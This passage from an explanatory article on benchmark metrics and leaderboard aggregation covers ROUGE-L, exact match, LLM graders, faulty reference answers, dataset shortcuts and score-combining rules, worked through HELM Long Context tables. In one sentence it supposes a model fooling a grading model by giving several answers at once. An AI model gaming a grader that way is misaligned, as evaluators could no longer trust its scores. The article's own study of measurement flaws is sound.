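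In the top row, the longest shared sequence is "Mill Bridge until March cables", five words. The summary has nine words and the reference twelve, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 5 / (9 + 12), or 0.48. This summary is correct, but it scores far below the one with the wrong month. Even the sentence about Oslo gets 0.35, because it shares "the", "will", "to" and "its" with the reference, so the chance level of ROUGE is above zero. Its ceiling is well below 1, since a good writer would rarely choose the same words as the reference.

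Researchers have long doubted how well ROUGE tracks human judgement. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) found only a weak rank correlation between the two over all the systems it tested, and a moderate one for systems that copy whole sentences from the article. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* points out that the correlation is higher when raters compare each summary with the reference, because they then reward similarity to the reference, as ROUGE does.

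The most useful evidence on language models comes from Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. They took 100 articles from each of two news datasets and had three people rate every summary for faithfulness to the article, coherence and relevance. They ranked the models by these ratings and by ROUGE-L, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau.

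| | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| XSUM | −0.27 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

On XSUM, models with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to write less faithful summaries, largely because the reference summaries were often unfaithful themselves. XSUM uses the bold opening of each BBC article as the reference summary, and raters judged only 37% of these openings faithful to the rest of the article. They judged 97% of the best language model's summaries faithful. Older, fine-tuned systems also got higher ROUGE-L scores than language models whose summaries people liked at least as much. Zhang and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work by Goyal and colleagues.

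In comparisons between language models only, people usually preferred the higher-scoring model's summaries when the ROUGE-L difference was more than 0.05. In HELM Long Context, ROUGE-L ranges from 0.110 to 0.176, and only 5 of the 55 pairs of models differ by more than 0.05. The threshold comes from short news summaries by older models and may not suit summaries of whole novels. Still, most of the order in that column is probably a poor guide to which model writes better summaries.

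### Question answering

For short open answers, *exact match* gives one point if the output equals the reference, ignoring differences such as capital letters and punctuation. *Token F1* gives partial credit, using the F1 formula with shared words as the true positives. HELM Long Context uses *string match*, which gives the point if the reference appears anywhere in the output. For example, one question asks for the address of a pub in a British soap opera, and the output must contain "46 Albert Square, Walford, London E20" to get the point.

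| Output | Exact match | Token F1 | String match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "46 Albert Square" | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| "64 Albert Square, Walford, London E20" | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| "The address is 46 Albert Square, Walford, London E20." | 0 | 0.86 | 1 |

The short answer would satisfy most people, but it scores zero on exact match and gets a lower F1 than the answer with the wrong house number. Token F1 works best when answers are a few words long and every word matters about equally. Liang and colleagues used it for HELM Lite because they considered it imperfect but still meaningful for short answers, and they advised readers to look at the outputs too.

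The chance level for open questions is close to zero, so a score of 10% can be real progress. The ceiling is below 100% whenever the list of accepted answers leaves out a correct one, such as "five" where the reference is "5".

Models lose points in a similar way when they get the format wrong. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 in HELM Lite even though the team had added an instruction to follow the format of the solved examples. In the conversation task of HELM Long Context, the model has to put a given string of random letters before the passage it repeats, and it scores zero without that string, however accurate the passage is.

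Multiple-choice scores can also depend on the format of a model's answers. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang found that Claude 3 answered MMLU's exam questions in full sentences until they added "Answer with only a single letter" to the prompt. The scores they measured for the models they tested differed from the developers' by up to five points, enough to change the order of some models. Claude 2.1 scored slightly higher than Mixtral 8x22B in the developers' figures (78.5 against 77.6) but lower in HELM (73.5 against 77.8). Format is only one possible reason for the differences.

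### Language models as graders

A language model can also do the grading, which avoids the penalty for unusual wording. How well this works depends on whether the grader has a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares "answer matching", where the grader gets the question and a reference answer and checks whether the model's answer means the same thing, with using a "judge", which assesses whether the answer is correct without a reference.

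Agreement was measured with Scott's π on a set of mathematics problems, where software can check answers reliably. Like kappa, π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the same problems | 0.26 |

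A tiny model with a reference answer graded much better than a model hundreds of times larger without one. On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, recent models with a reference answer agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. When strong judges had no reference answer, more than 80% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers. The multiple-choice version did badly mainly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve unaided.

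The grading method also changed rankings. Llama 4 Scout, for example, dropped sharply on GPQA when it had to write its own answers. But these results only cover questions with a single correct answer, and more than half of the original questions were discarded to meet that requirement. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the grader, for instance by giving several answers at once.

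Summaries are harder to score because there is no single correct summary to match. Chandak and colleagues suggest giving the judge a list of criteria instead. Balepur and colleagues tested judges on a task of that kind, giving them a definition and examples of each writing error. The best judge had a kappa of 0.53 on questions from NLP datasets, which is high enough for finding patterns over thousands of items but too low to trust its verdict on any one of them. A judge is probably still better than ROUGE for comparing summaries, if someone has first checked its verdicts against people's ratings on the same kind of text.

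### Wrong reference answers

All of these metrics depend on the reference being right. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Some have the wrong answer marked as correct, some have two correct options or none, and others refer to a missing equation or survey. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, including one whose marked answer for how to prevent Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa.

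If every faulty question had a wrong answer key, a model that knew everything would score about 93.5% on MMLU. The real ceiling is less certain, because a model can often guess the intended meaning of an unclear question. But leading scores are already above 91%, which leaves little room for gains that reflect more knowledge.

Gema and colleagues also report large changes in rank after removing the faulty questions. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology, but this is less dramatic than it sounds because the new ranking covered only ten models, fewer than the original. Also, only 43 virology questions remained, and Llama tied for first with three other models, one question ahead of the model in fifth.

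Vendrow et al. (2025) tried to make a score of 100% possible in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They took samples from 15 older datasets and gave each question to several models. If at least one model disagreed with the reference answer, a person inspected the question and then kept it, corrected the answer or removed it. They called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks. This method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the reference answer, so some errors probably remain.

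On three reading datasets, including SQuAD and HotPotQA, between 77% and 91% of the models' apparent mistakes were due to the dataset. The figure was 48% for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 10% for a dataset about what pronouns refer to. Two of the HELM Long Context datasets take their questions from SQuAD and HotPotQA, so the highest achievable score on them is probably below 100% too.

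Cleaning the data also revealed real model errors. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats per bus, got exactly 737, and rounded up to 738 buses. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Attributing the last 5% of errors on GSM8K to bad labels would have hidden this.

Newer and harder datasets also contain errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, found errors in 42% of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, a dataset of very hard mathematics, then revised 135 of them and removed 12. During the evaluation of the Leipzig benchmark, the problem writers corrected four reference answers, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. When models are as good as the people who write the questions, a mismatch may well mean that the reference answer is wrong.

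Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) uses statistics to choose which ones experts should review. For example, a question is suspicious if strong models miss it and weak models get it right. In nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions selected this way were faulty. The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so it suits individual datasets better than a mixed suite.

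Repairing a dataset can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and a language model wrote many of the added options. Balepur and colleagues describe a question about the change in an element's atomic number, to which the answer is "zero". One of the added options, "does not change", means the same thing but is marked wrong.

### Scoring without doing the task

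Wrong labels lower the maximum score, but a dataset can also contain shortcuts that raise the score a model can reach without the ability being tested. The best-known case is SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Its makers showed people a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was certainly true, one that might be true and one that was certainly false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program on these sentences without the captions. It labelled 67% of them correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34%.

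Many of the clues were single words. The writers often used "nobody" or "no" to make a sentence false, and general words such as "animal" or "outdoors" to make one true. An example in their instructions used a general word this way, and many writers seem to have copied it. One of the best systems of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but only 72.7% on the items that the simple program got wrong.

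Having language models write the sentences doesn't solve this. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in sentences from three models. Programs trained on one model's sentences also worked better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests the models write in similar ways.

Multiple-choice options also contain clues. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. This doesn't mean that models use such clues when they can see the question. Some models may also succeed without the question by inferring what it is about, such as recycling when the options are a soda can, motor oil, medicine and a styrofoam plate, and then answering it properly.

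Balepur and colleagues tried to separate these cases. They asked models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and counted a shortcut only if the answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. On TruthfulQA, the share of items with a shortcut fell from 83% to 6%. Removing the items with shortcuts from 12 datasets did not change the ranking of ten models. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places, more than removing items at random did. So shortcuts may distort what a score means without changing how models rank, at least among models as far apart in ability as these ten.

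### Many right answers, one reference

Even a perfect reference causes trouble if other answers are just as good. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, treats this as a property of the task. His "reliability ceiling" is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input removes:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before seeing the input, in bits, and I(X; Y) is the number of bits that the input provides. R* is 1 for arithmetic, because the problem determines the answer, and lower for summaries or stories. Part of the gap comes from missing information that a user could supply, such as the length of the summary. The rest comes from matters of taste, which no extra information can settle.

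R* isn't the highest possible score. Suppose a dataset has 1,024 equally likely answers (10 bits) and each question narrows these to two equally good ones (1 bit). R* is then 9/10, but if the reference answer is chosen at random from those two, no model can expect to match it exactly more than half the time.

Majumdar proves that models' scores in two independent runs can't correlate perfectly if R* is below 1 and the score is decided by exact match against one randomly chosen reference. In the example, two models that always choose at random among the good answers are equally good. On 100 questions, both will score about 50, but the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so luck alone decides which one ranks higher. Majumdar concludes that aggregate scores are misleading when they combine such tasks with tasks that have definite answers, because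 good results on the tasks with definite answers can hide noisy rankings on the others.

The proof shows only that the correlation is below 1, so it could still be 0.99. Using more questions or several references per question would reduce the noise, and a metric that gives partial credit behaves differently from exact match. Majumdar's example of a misleading leaderboard, the second Open LLM Leaderboard, is also weak, because most of its datasets have definite answers. The argument applies better to HELM Long Context, which averages ROUGE-L scores for summaries of novels with scores for multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Each summary is compared with one reference.

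### The four kinds of task compared

The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest scores of the 11 models in HELM Long Context, with its multiple-choice dataset used in place of a classification dataset. The gap between the best and worst models is 0.35 on HotPotQA and 0.066 on summarisation. ROUGE-L scores fall within a narrow part of the scale, so the small gap on summarisation doesn't show that the models are almost equally good at it.

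| Task | Unit | Chance level | Ceiling | Range in HELM Long Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Share of correct labels, or a correlation | 1/*k* for *k* equally common labels; 0 for Matthews correlation | 100%, less label errors | 0.72–0.97 |
| Sentence similarity | Correlation with human ratings | 0 | Below 1, depending on how well raters agree | No such dataset |
| Summarisation | Word overlap with a reference | Above 0 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L | Unknown, but well below 1 | 0.110–0.176 |
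| Question answering, open | Share of matching answers, or word overlap | Near 0 | 100%, less label errors and good answers missing from the references | 0.56–0.88 (SQuAD), 0.35–0.70 (HotPotQA) |

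## How are unlike scores combined into one ranking?

Any rule for combining scores sets how much a gain on one dataset counts against a loss on another. HELM Long Context is a good test case because its five datasets use four different metrics and the models' scores cover very different ranges. GPT-4.1 comes first under every rule below, but each of the next four models comes second under at least one of them.

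These are the scores that Mai and Attia published. "Retrieval" is the task with the long conversation.

| Model | SQuAD | HotPotQA | Multiple choice | Summarisation | Retrieval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 |
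| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 |
| Nova Premier | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.137 | 0.161 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.497 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.469 |
| Nova Lite | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.148 | 0.111 | 0.404 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.113 | 0.170 | 0.395 |
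| Nova Pro | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.392 |

Most of the disagreement concerns GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Palmyra X5 and Llama 4 Maverick, or mini, Flash, Palmyra and Maverick for short.

### Plain averages

The simplest rule adds up a model's scores and divides by the number of datasets, *D*:

plain mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_D) / D

GLUE and SuperGLUE ranked models by their mean score, and the later HELM leaderboards do the same, including HELM Long Context and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025). Anyone can check the mean with a calculator, and adding other models to the leaderboard doesn't change it.

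The usual objection to adding scores is that they may be in different units. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, give an invented example with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. On three of the tasks, system A is the worst and system C is the best. But A has the best total, 16.72 against C's 20.23, because scores on one of the other tasks run from 10 to 15 and outweigh the rest.

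A plain mean also has to treat either datasets or items as equal. The formula above gives every dataset the same weight. The alternative is to pool all the items, so that a dataset with *n* items gets a weight proportional to *n*:

per-item mean = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + n_D s_D) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_D)

Averaging over all items can weight datasets very differently from averaging over dataset scores. HELM Capabilities, a HELM leaderboard for general ability from March 2025, uses five datasets that range from 448 items (GPQA) to about 12,000 (MMLU-Pro). Pooling all their items would give MMLU-Pro about 65% of the weight and GPQA about 2%. HELM Capabilities instead uses at most 1,000 items per dataset and averages the dataset scores, so each dataset gets 20%. For HELM Arabic, Stanford CRFM set the same limit for each subset of the data to reduce such imbalances. In HELM Long Context, every dataset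 has 100 items, so both methods give the same average.

Per-item averaging makes sense if the items are a fair sample of what users will ask. Public datasets are rarely such a sample, and their size mostly reflects how cheaply their makers could produce questions. Per-item averaging also requires a score for each item, which a correlation doesn't provide.

Weighting every dataset equally can still favour one task. Three of the five HELM Long Context datasets involve answering questions, so question answering gets 60% of the weight. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022), a set of voting rules for benchmarks, lets users group datasets by task and give each group equal weight. If we average the three question-answering scores and then average the result with the summarisation and retrieval scores, Palmyra moves from fourth place to second.

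### Effective weight

In a plain mean of five datasets, each dataset has a stated weight of 20%. Its *effective weight*, or its influence on the final ranking, also depends on how widely the models' scores vary on that dataset. If every model scored 0.15 on summarisation, the dataset would add 0.03 to each model's mean and have no effect on the ranking.

One way to measure effective weight is to split up the variance of the aggregate score:

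effective weight of dataset d = w_d × cov(scores on d, aggregate scores) / var(aggregate scores)

Here w_d is the stated weight, and the covariance measures how far scores on the dataset rise and fall with the aggregate. The effective weights of all the datasets add up to 1. For the plain mean of HELM Long Context, they are:

| Dataset | Lowest to highest score | Standard deviation | Stated weight | Effective weight |
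|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.56–0.88 | 0.106 | 20% | 34% |
| HotPotQA | 0.35–0.70 | 0.104 | 20% | 33% |
| Multiple choice | 0.72–0.97 | 0.063 | 20% | 17% |
| Retrieval | 0.099–0.256 | 0.045 | 20% | 12% |
| Summarisation | 0.110–0.176 | 0.021 | 20% | 5% |

Two datasets of open questions account for two thirds of the differences between the models' mean scores. Removing the summarisation column does not change any model's rank, and Llama 4 Scout gains almost nothing from having the best summarisation score.

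When scores are averaged, a high score on one dataset can put a model first. Gemini 2.0 Flash led HELM Capabilities with a mean of 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Claude was best on two of the five datasets, Palmyra-X-004 on a third and DeepSeek v3 on a fourth. Stanford CRFM (2025) attributes Gemini's lead mainly to its high score on the fifth, Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

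A low effective weight isn't always a fault. Small differences in ROUGE-L reveal little about summary quality, so it may be just as well that they barely affect the plain mean. But nobody chose the low weight for that reason. A team that distrusts a metric would do better to lower its stated weight or leave the metric out, so that readers can see the decision.

### Rescaling between chance and maximum

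The second Open LLM Leaderboard rescaled each dataset so that guessing earned 0 points and a perfect score 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Rescaling scores so that chance level becomes 0 makes a low score easier to read, but it also changes the datasets' weights, as Hugging Face pointed out. On a dataset with two options per question, the formula stretches the range from 50–100 to 0–100, so one raw point becomes two. With four options, one raw point becomes 1.33, and with ten, 1.11. Where the chance level is already zero, the scores stay the same.

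Hugging Face illustrated the effect with two imaginary models and two hard datasets. One dataset requires written answers and has a chance level of zero. The other has two options per question.

| | Written answers | Two options | Raw average | Two options, rescaled | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 25 | 0 | 5 |

Model A leads on the raw average only because it did better at what was probably guessing. After rescaling, model B leads, as it should if written answers are the only place where either model showed any ability. (Hugging Face's own figures are looser. They put model A's average at almost 0 and give model B about 1 point for the two-option questions.)

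The ranking reverses only because the table sets negative scores to zero, a step the formula leaves out. Model B's 40 is below chance, so the formula gives −20. With that score, model B would average −5 and model A would still be ahead. Setting negative scores to zero is reasonable if they are due to bad luck. But on a dataset with thousands of questions, 40% is far too low to be bad luck, and the model more likely misread the format or picked up a systematic error.

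In HELM Long Context, only the multiple-choice dataset has a substantial chance level, 0.25 for its four options. Rescaling that column so that chance scores 0 moves Flash ahead of mini, 0.519 to 0.518, because mini had the lowest multiple-choice score of the four models and rescaling widens every gap in the column by a third.

Rescaling requires a known maximum. HELM Capabilities could rescale scores from WildBench, a dataset of user requests on which judge models grade responses from 1 to 10, by mapping 1 to 0 and 10 to 1. Other metrics have no upper limit. Colombo and colleagues give the example of BARTScore, the automatic metric for summaries. ROUGE-L has a maximum, but rescaling to it leaves the scores in the same narrow band.

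### Standardising by spread

To give datasets similar influence, we can use the models' own scores to set the scale. One version gives the worst model on each dataset 0 and the best model 1:

worst-to-best score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Another subtracts the dataset's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

standardised score = (score − mean) / standard deviation

A model with a standardised score of 1 on a dataset scored one standard deviation above the average model. Ren and colleagues standardised their capability benchmarks this way.

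When each column in HELM Long Context is rescaled between its worst and best scores, the models in second to fifth place are mini (0.699), Palmyra (0.692), Maverick (0.690) and Flash (0.689). When the scores are standardised instead, the order is Palmyra (0.56), Maverick (0.55), mini (0.54) and Flash (0.53). The results differ because standardising uses every score in a column, while the first method uses only the highest and lowest. Standardising helps Palmyra because its retrieval score of 0.256 is unusually far above the rest.

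Both methods treat a narrow spread of scores as a matter of units, although it may mean that the models are about equally good. If all the models score between 0.96 and 0.97 on a saturated dataset and the differences are just noise, standardising makes this noise count as much as the differences on a dataset that separates models well. In HELM Long Context, a difference of 0.01 in ROUGE-L counts as much as one of 0.05 on HotPotQA. This is probably unfair, because ROUGE-L probably doesn't measure quality as well as the HotPotQA score does.

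Both methods also make a model's score depend on the other models in the table. Adding a very weak model extends the range of a column and shrinks the gaps between the other models in that column.

### The geometric mean

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_D)^(1/D)

The geometric mean rewards relative improvement. Raising a ROUGE-L score from 0.10 to 0.11 helps as much as raising an accuracy from 0.50 to 0.55, since both are gains of 10%. Multiplying all of a dataset's scores by a constant doesn't change the ranking, so one dataset can report fractions and another percentages.

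Palmyra ranks second in HELM Long Context by this rule, with 0.429, ahead of mini with 0.428. Flash and Maverick follow, both at about 0.421. Palmyra's retrieval score is 23% higher than mini's, but that lead adds less than 0.01 to the plain mean.

The geometric mean penalizes uneven performance. A model with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has a plain mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. (BIG-Bench Extra Hard uses the harmonic mean, which penalizes unevenness more and would give 0.18.) The penalty is useful if a model has to be at least adequate at everything. But a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so it works badly after rescaling for chance, when a weak model can easily get a zero on a hard dataset. It is also unsuitable for scores that can be negative, such as correlations.

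### Mean win rate

All the rules so far use the size of the scores. We can avoid the problem of units altogether by looking only at which model did better on each dataset:

win rate on a dataset = (models beaten + ½ × models tied) / (number of models − 1)

A model's *mean win rate* is the average of its win rates over all datasets. Maverick, for example, beats six of the ten other models on SQuAD and ties with one, so its win rate there is 0.65. It has a win rate of 0.55 on HotPotQA and 0.80 on each of the remaining datasets, so its mean is 0.72. That puts it second, ahead of Flash (0.70), Palmyra (0.67) and mini (0.65). This order is nearly the reverse of the order by plain mean.

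Mini ranks second by plain mean but fifth by win rate, because a win rate ignores the size of a win. On HotPotQA, mini leads the other three models by at least 0.07, one of the largest gaps among these four in the table. In the plain mean, this lead makes up for a weak multiple-choice score. In the win rate, it counts no more than a lead of 0.001 would, while the multiple-choice score puts mini behind GPT-4.1 and six other models.

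HELM ranked models by mean win rate in its original version and in HELM Lite. Liang and colleagues considered a plain average for HELM Lite, and granted that it is easy to understand and means something by itself. They rejected it because averaging different metrics is "dubious semantically", and argued that a win means the same thing whatever the unit. They also acknowledged that nobody can interpret a mean win rate without knowing which other models were compared.

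Fifteen months later, HELM Capabilities went back to the plain mean. Stanford CRFM explained that the mean win rate depends on which models are compared, and that tiny differences in score can change it by reversing ranks. On the retrieval dataset in HELM Long Context, for example, Flash, Maverick, GPT-4.1 and mini score 0.216, 0.215, 0.214 and 0.208. If Maverick had scored 0.213, it would have dropped behind GPT-4.1 on that dataset and tied with Flash for second place overall.

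HELM Capabilities changed the datasets as well as the rule. Its scores all run from 0 to 1 once the WildBench grades are rescaled, and four of its five metrics are forms of accuracy, so averaging them is less dubious than averaging accuracy with ROUGE-L. HELM Long Context kept the plain mean even though it includes ROUGE-L, so the original objection applies to it.

Datasets also have effective weights under the mean win rate, which gives each one a similar influence, however noisy it is. If we remove the summarisation column, Maverick falls from second place to fourth and Palmyra takes second. Maverick's high place under this rule therefore depends on its summaries of novels, whose scores have little effect on the plain mean.

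### Borda count and Kemeny consensus

The mean win rate is much older than language models. In an election where voters rank all the candidates, the *Borda count* gives a candidate one point for every rival below it on each ballot. In a benchmark, the datasets are the voters. With 11 models, the best on a dataset gets 10 points and the worst gets 0:

Borda count = sum over datasets of (number of models − rank on the dataset)

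If tied models share their points equally, a model's Borda count is its mean win rate times the number of datasets times the number of rivals. Maverick, with a mean win rate of 0.72 on 5 datasets against 10 rivals, has a Borda count of 0.72 × 5 × 10 = 36. Borda count and mean win rate produce the same ranking if every model has a score on every dataset.

MTEB, the suite for embedding models, now ranks models on its leaderboard by Borda count, the same rule that HELM used under another name before switching to a plain average. Both choices are defensible, since MTEB combines accuracies with correlations and several kinds of search score, which makes a plain average harder to defend there than in HELM.

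The *Kemeny consensus* uses the same rankings but asks which overall order contradicts them least:

Kemeny consensus = the order that minimises the sum, over datasets, of the pairs of models it ranks differently from the dataset

Colombo and colleagues regard this as the ideal rule, but it takes a lot of computation. A computer can search the roughly 40 million possible orders of 11 models, but the 30 systems in one version of the GLUE leaderboard have more than 10³² possible orders. No known method finds the best order quickly for every large table, so Colombo and colleagues use the Borda count as an approximation. In theory, the Borda order can have up to five times as many contradictions as the best order, though it usually does much better.

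For HELM Long Context, the Kemeny consensus puts Maverick and Flash in second and third place, in either order, followed by mini and Palmyra. The Borda count puts Palmyra ahead of mini, even though mini beats Palmyra on three of the five datasets. Palmyra gets more Borda points because it also beats many other models on the datasets where it beats mini.

The number of contradictions also shows how well the data support any order at all. Across five datasets, the six pairs among mini, Flash, Palmyra and Maverick give 30 comparisons, of which three are ties. The Kemeny order contradicts 12 of the remaining 27, the Borda order 13 and the order by plain mean 14. Even the best possible order contradicts almost half of these comparisons, so it is not surprising that different rules disagree.

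### The rules side by side

This table lists places two to five in HELM Long Context under each rule. GPT-4.1 is always first.

| Rule | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | mini | Flash | Palmyra | Maverick |
| Mean after rescaling for chance | Flash | mini | Palmyra | Maverick |
| Mean of worst-to-best scores | mini | Palmyra | Maverick | Flash |
| Mean of standardised scores | Palmyra | Maverick | mini | Flash |
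| Geometric mean | Palmyra | mini | Flash | Maverick |
| Mean win rate or Borda count | Maverick | Flash | Palmyra | mini |
| Kemeny consensus | Maverick or Flash | Flash or Maverick | mini | Palmyra |

Each of these four models comes second under some respectable rule for combining scores, so a company could advertise any of them as the runner-up. That is a good reason to choose the rule before seeing the scores.

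Under every rule, the same four models follow GPT-4.1, and Nova Lite, Nova Pro and GPT-4.1 nano take the last three places. Kendall's tau between the plain mean and the mean win rate is 0.76, but almost all of that agreement comes from pairs of models that are far apart. The four models in the table have plain means within 0.011 of each other, and with only 100 items per dataset, gaps of that size may well be due to chance.

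### Are rankings safer than averages?

Colombo and colleagues argue that rules based on ranks are more robust. They tested this by simulating scores for 20 systems with a known true order on 20 tasks of 20 items each. They then corrupted some of the tasks so that the scores favoured the systems in reverse order. They measured a rule's error as the share of pairs of systems it put in the wrong order, and counted the rule as failing when the error passed 0.75.

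The comparison covers the plain mean and two versions of the Borda count. The one-level version ranks the systems on each item and adds up the ranks. The two-level version combines the item rankings into one ranking per task, then combines the task rankings. The three columns apparently stand for three levels of noise in the data.

| Rule | Corrupted tasks out of 20 before the rule fails | | |
|---|---|---|---|
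| Plain mean | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| One-level Borda count | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Two-level Borda count | 10 | 11 | 11 |

The two-level version fails only when about half the tasks are corrupt, which is the most any voting method can tolerate. The plain mean can fail when only two tasks are corrupt.

However, the design of the simulation explains much of this. On an honest task, each system's average score is higher than that of the next-best system by an amount φ, which is between 0 and 1. On a corrupted task, the difference is always 1, in the wrong direction. With *c* corrupted tasks, the plain mean therefore starts to reverse the order when

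c × 1 > (20 − c) × φ

If φ is 0.2, four corrupted tasks are enough, because the scores on each spread five times as widely as those on an uncorrupted task, but if φ is 1, more than ten are needed. So the experiment mainly shows what happens when the corrupted tasks also have the largest effective weight. Standardising each task first would probably have protected the mean almost as well, but this test compared only the plain mean and the Borda counts.

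The one-level version has a milder form of the same problem. When φ is small, the ranking on a single item from an uncorrupted task is mostly noise, while items from a corrupted task rank the systems quite consistently. The corrupted items therefore have disproportionate influence. Combining the items within each task first removes most of the noise, and each task then gets one vote.

Real datasets rarely rank models backwards, but they more often have noisy scores because some reference answers are wrong or the metric tracks quality poorly. Converting each dataset's scores to ranks limits how much one noisy dataset can distort the combined result, but it also discards the size of the differences between models on all the good datasets. If the suite's metrics have similar units and spreads, losing that information may well outweigh the benefit.

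*Vote'n'Rank* offers eight voting rules in all. Rofin and colleagues applied several of them to GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards of 30 and 22 entries. On GLUE, every rule chose the same winner as the plain mean. On SuperGLUE, three did not:

- Plurality, which counts only first places.
- The Dowdall rule, which gives 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on.
- The Copeland rule, which takes the number of systems that a system beats on most datasets and subtracts the number that beat it.

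The human baseline on the GLUE leaderboard rose by up to 13 places. It ranked second under the Plurality and Dowdall voting rules because people had the best score on several datasets, despite a lower average.

Some rules designed to find a single winner are poor at ranking the other models. Plurality left 25 of the 30 GLUE entries tied with others. In HELM Long Context, it would give GPT-4.1 three points, Palmyra and Llama 4 Scout one each, and the other eight models none. Scout would tie for second place because of a ROUGE-L lead of 0.002.

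Rofin and colleagues also report Kendall's tau between each rule and the plain mean, but these figures look wrong. They report a tau of 0.41 for the Borda count on GLUE, yet the Borda count and the plain mean picked the same top seven and bottom seven systems. That agreement fixes the order of 273 of the 435 pairs of systems, so tau would average about 0.63 even if the order within the top, middle and bottom groups were random. A tau of 0.41 would mean that the two rules mostly reversed each other within the groups, which is very unlikely because they use the same scores. The matching top and bottom groups are safer evidence, and they suggest that the two rules agree fairly well on GLUE.

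Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings meets every reasonable requirement, so voting theory can't settle which rule is best. A plain mean suits comparable metrics because it is easy to check and keeps the size of the differences between scores, but a Borda count is easier to justify when the metrics use unrelated units. In both cases, a second ranking by another rule takes little work to compute, and places that are the same in both rankings are more trustworthy.

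### Missing scores

Every formula so far assumes that each model has a score on every dataset. But a model may lack a score because a test costs too much to run, an input is too long for the model, or the developer has withdrawn it. The method used to fill these gaps can affect the ranking more than the combining rule does.

Suppose HELM Long Context had no summarisation score for Maverick. With the full data, Maverick is fifth by plain mean and second by mean win rate. Without that one score, its place depends on how the leaderboard handles the gap:

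| Treatment of the gap | Maverick's result | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Average the four scores it has | 0.609 | 1st |
| Count the missing score as zero | 0.487 | 7th |
| Average its win rates on the four datasets | 0.70 | 3rd |
| Give it the average number of Borda points on the missing dataset | 33 points | 5th |

Averaging the available scores puts Maverick ahead of GPT-4.1, even though Maverick beats GPT-4.1 on only one dataset. Maverick has no summarisation score, and because every model scores low on summarisation, skipping that dataset raises its mean. A developer could exploit this by not submitting results for the datasets with the lowest scores. Counting a missing score as zero removes that incentive but also penalises models whose scores are missing for other reasons.

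This problem affects mean win rates less because the average win rate across models is 0.5 on every dataset, hard or easy. A developer can still raise its model's mean win rate by leaving out the datasets on which the model does worse than its rivals.

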